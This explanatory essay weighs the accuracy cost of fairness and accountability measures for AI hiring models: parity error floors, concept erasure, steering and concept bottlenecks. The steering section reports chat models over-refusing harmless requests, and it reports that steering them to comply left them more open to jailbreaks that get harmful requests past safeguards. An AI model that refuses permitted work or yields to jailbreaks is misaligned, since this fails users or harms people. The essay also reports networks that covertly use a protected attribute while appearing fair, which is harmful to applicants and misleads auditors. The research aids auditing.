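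Overall accuracy can hide this error. If the second group makes up only a tenth of applicants, interviewing half of each group can give an overall error of 2%, all of it in the smaller group. Relaxing the rule to allow a gap in interview rates lowers the floor by the size of that gap, so an employer that accepts a 15-point difference faces a floor of 5 points instead of 20.

The floor applies to total error, so it doesn't show how much error a correction will add. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned at least $50,000 a year. This was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, so the floor under exact parity is 19.7 points. The uncorrected network's error rates for men and women already summed to 27.5 points.

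They then penalised the network whenever a second network could predict a person's sex from its last-layer activations. A moderate penalty cut the gap in positive predictions from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points, to 2.8, but raised the error to 20.1%.

### Rules without a floor, and labels that mislead

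A rule that only forbids a name from changing the decision imposes no such minimum error. In the example above, a model that interviews exactly the 50 and 30 qualified applicants makes no errors, and swapping the names doesn't change its decisions. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a rule requiring equal error rates also allows a perfect model.

The name rule can still reduce accuracy if names help to predict who will do well among applicants with otherwise identical résumés. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large second group would succeed. A model that selects only the first group for interviews is wrong about 45% of these applicants, while one that treats everyone alike is wrong about 50%. If the shares were 70% and 60%, interviewing everyone would be most accurate, so ignoring names would not reduce accuracy. The rule therefore reduces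 accuracy only for borderline applicants, and the law requires employers to accept that loss.

All these calculations count a decision as an error if it disagrees with the recorded label. Suppose 50 applicants in the second group were qualified, but past managers overlooked 20 of them, so the records show only 30. A model that interviews the right 50 from each group then has a measured error rate of 20% in the second group, even though it made no mistakes. In that case, accuracy appears to fall because the correction is working as intended. The census labels have the same problem because they record people's earnings, which may reflect discrimination.

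An employer can't assume that every loss of accuracy comes from bad labels, though. To check, it can have people relabel a sample of applications without seeing the names or past decisions, then measure accuracy on that sample.

### Equal outcomes through hidden awareness

Producing equal outcomes can conflict with ignoring names. In the example, a model can select 40 people from each group for interviews by applying a higher standard to the first group, but then it has to distinguish the groups.

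In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that networks do this without being explicitly trained to. They trained image networks on photographs of faces to predict one attribute, such as smiling, while penalising differences in the rate of positive predictions between groups, such as young and old people. They then trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the last layer's activations.

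In 71 of 72 combinations of attributes, a stronger penalty for unequal outcomes went with more accurate prediction of the protected attribute, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict which faces the dataset labelled attractive, enforcing equal outcomes raised the accuracy of predicting sex by more than 8 points, to 98%.

The title refers to a second network they built, which has one output f for the task and another output g for the protected attribute. It makes decisions from the sum

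F = f + a₁g + a₂

which openly adjusts each person's score by apparent group. It reached about the same accuracy as the penalised networks at the same gap in outcomes, and in some cases it closely reproduced their decisions. This allowed Lohaus and colleagues to identify people who would have received a positive decision if their apparent sex or race had been different. They argue that such models are likely to be unlawful in many US settings, since a 1991 amendment to the employment statute bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

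The result applies to networks trained to equalise outcomes with a penalty or with altered training labels. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect it to hold for methods that remove the attribute from the activations. For an auditor, this means a model with equal interview rates can still fail the counterfactual-pair test, and a correction aimed at the rates may cause the failure.

### The price of complete erasure

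Completely removing the attribute prevents this hidden use of it but brings back the floor. If a decision depends only on activations that are statistically independent of the group, both groups must receive positive decisions at equal rates, whatever the later layers compute. LEACE doesn't achieve this independence because it leaves nonlinear information behind, which nonlinear erasure tries to remove.

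Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published the strongest results so far in October. Their method uses an autoencoder. One network turns the activation h into an erased version z, and another tries to rebuild h from z and the attribute's label c. Training minimises

‖h − d(z, c)‖² + λ · dependence(z, c)

where d is the rebuilding network. The second term estimates any statistical dependence between z and c, including nonlinear dependence. Since d receives the label separately, z has no need to carry it and can use its capacity for everything else.

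On the Bias in Bios biographies, leakage was measured by how accurately a new nonlinear probe predicted gender, and utility by how accurately another probe predicted profession. Always guessing "male" gives a gender accuracy of 53.7%. With BERT activations and gender accuracy at about 56%, the new method, which uses no profession labels, kept profession accuracy at about 74%. The earlier method Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), kept about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them, which is about 18 and 13 points lower.

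Comparing the results with unedited activations shows what loss remains:

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% → about 74% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 84.8% → 76.3% | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 83.4% → about 81% | 2.4 |

Llama lost the least capability, but its activations also kept the most gender information. In BERT, stronger erasure lowered gender accuracy to 54.7% and profession accuracy to 72.3%. These figures are all somewhat optimistic, because Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method.

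Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduces performance less in more capable models, which separate gender from profession better. They suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. What a model has learned can explain only part of the loss. Most nurses in these biographies are women, but a classifier whose input is unrelated to gender must label men and women as nurses at the same rate, so it must make some errors. The argument behind Zhao and Gordon's bound works for 28 professions as well as for two outcomes, so even a better model can't reduce the loss below a minimum.

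Simai and colleagues simulated activations from three hidden variables and tied one of them more and more closely to the protected attribute. Erasing the attribute preserved the two unrelated variables almost perfectly but removed more of the third as the tie strengthened. If the attribute is closely tied to job skills in an employer's data, erasing it will damage the model's information about those skills. Akbari and colleagues found that skewed samples make this damage worse, so an engineer should balance the groups within each profession before fitting the eraser.

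The dialect data consists of tweets, with race labels inferred from dialect. The two tasks are to predict whether a tweet mentions another user and to predict its sentiment. The new method roughly matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels when predicting mentions, and did better than it at predicting sentiment when little racial information remained. Three further kinds of probe predicted race with 53–57% accuracy in the mention data, where guessing scores 50%, and 62–64% in the sentiment data, where guessing scores 63%. Task accuracy was 69–71% for mentions and 62–67% for sentiment. Always guessing "happy" would score about 55% for sentiment, so the erased activations had limited use for that task.

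Some dependence also remained. A direct statistical test detected it in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, but in samples of 5,000 tweets it was detected in 13 of 20 for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment. An audit with a small test set could therefore wrongly report complete erasure.

These results are for classifiers that read a single vector per text. In a chatbot, errors can also accumulate from one token to the next. In a test on toxicity, Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's final activations at every step with ones rebuilt by an autoencoder, and the model no longer produced usable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the concept did similar damage. A larger autoencoder brought perplexity down to 10.9, which is usable but still well above normal.

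### Side effects of steering

Steering takes less work to apply than erasure, but general tests can miss what it damages. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four chat models to stop them refusing harmless requests. They tested the models' general ability and whether the models refused plainly harmful requests, both when asked directly and when the request was behind a "jailbreak", text designed to get past a model's safeguards.

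In Llama 3.1 8B, the five steering methods changed MMLU scores by between −8 and +3 points, mostly within the range of chance. Safety on plain harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.97 before steering and between 0.87 and 0.98 after. With jailbreaks, it fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. Goyal and Daumé explain that jailbroken requests have activations close to those of harmless ones, so steering towards compliance affects both.

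A hiring model edited to reduce the influence of religion could fail similarly. It might still answer a direct question about hijabs and dress codes correctly but miss the same issue in one line of a long cover letter. Tests of related knowledge should therefore include versions of each question that raise the issue less directly.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using tests of fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and social bias. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written instruction also caused more side effects. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect mostly held up in the smaller model, but 11 of 13 methods reduced the answers' relevance to the question more than they did in English. An employer whose applicants write in several languages should measure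 the side effects in each language.

Their steering added concepts to text and did not remove a protected attribute, so the comparison with instructions applies only loosely to bias correction. Anti-bias instructions often failed in the realistic hiring tests described earlier, and an instruction with few side effects is no use if decisions still depend on the name. It makes sense to try the instruction first and edit activations only if decisions still change within counterfactual pairs.

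Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains. Reversal is a useful second control because a side effect that changes sign with the direction probably comes from something the direction encodes, while one that is harmful both ways is more likely to come from disrupting the network in general.

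*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering fine-tuned models mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, and warned that aggregate scores hide this problem. Auditors of fine-tuned models should therefore take particular care to check which answers changed, as well as how much the overall bias score moved.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) automates part of the search for side effects by proposing differences between the original and changed models' free-text answers and then testing them. One intervention introduced promotional content and occasional hate speech, but neither showed up clearly in scores based on a single answer token.

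### What concept bottlenecks lose and leak

A concept bottleneck bases its decision only on named concepts, which should make it accountable, but this restriction may reduce accuracy more than published results suggest. Published models name the species in a standard set of bird photographs with more than 70% accuracy, using concepts such as beak shape and wing colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this accuracy the concepts can explain by giving classifiers only the human concept labels for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time.

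This isn't a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and an image can show degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But another test also suggests that the concept scores carry information their names don't describe. When Saralajew and colleagues limited the network to small patches of the image, the accuracy of identifying species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, apparently because the scores had been including information from the rest of the bird. On this dataset, making the scores roughly match their names lowered accuracy by about 29 points. Even the restricted network often used the bird's head to score concepts about its wings and tail.

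Researchers call this extra information in the scores leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that models need some leakage to stay accurate, because real lists of concepts are incomplete. He argues that leakage can be benign if the model is accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts.

In hiring, a score for "relevant experience" that also reflects an applicant's writing ability may be harmless, but one that reflects sex defeats the purpose of the bottleneck. An auditor can check for this by training a probe to predict sex from the concept scores of applicants with identical true concept labels. An AUC above chance on new applicants means that the scores carry information about sex beyond the concepts. Adding a missing concept to the list is usually better than tolerating the leak.

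*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two more general tests. One retrains the model with shuffled concepts, after which accuracy should be at chance if the model relies on the concepts' meaning. The other replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should improve its decisions. In the paper's experiments, this replacement raised accuracy for three designs, including the paper's own, but sharply lowered it for a "label-free" design, which had been using information about the answer contained in small differences between the scores.

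A low leakage score isn't enough by itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage predicted the answer directly from the image, without using its concepts.

### When accountability is cheap

Most hiring decisions are subject to the rule that a name must not change the outcome. The claim that accountability need not reduce capability much is most plausible for this rule. It holds when the rest of the application already contains what the employer needs to know, the labels are sound, and the edit changes little else. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks support the claim: gaps between groups nearly disappeared, while MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. That range is also a reason to measure the loss for each model.

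A correction provably reduces accuracy when the rule requires equal rates, the base rates differ, and the uncorrected model's errors are below the minimum possible under equal rates. Complete erasure imposes the same requirement. Bottlenecks lose accuracy when their concepts leave out something the decision needs. An employer subject only to the name rule can avoid most of these losses by choosing a narrower correction.

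Labour is the only cost that can't be avoided by choosing a different rule. Computing time is minor. Simai and colleagues' longest training run took about nine minutes with BERT activations and 21 with DeepSeek's, on a single data-centre chip. Labels are the harder part, and Espinosa Zarlenga describes large sets of concept labels as costly and difficult to obtain. But most of this work depends on the number of model versions, not the number of decisions. If an audit takes 100 hours, that is about a third of a second per application for an employer with a million applications, and 12 minutes for one with 500. Small employers will therefore be able to afford accountability mainly if the vendor does the work once and shares the results.
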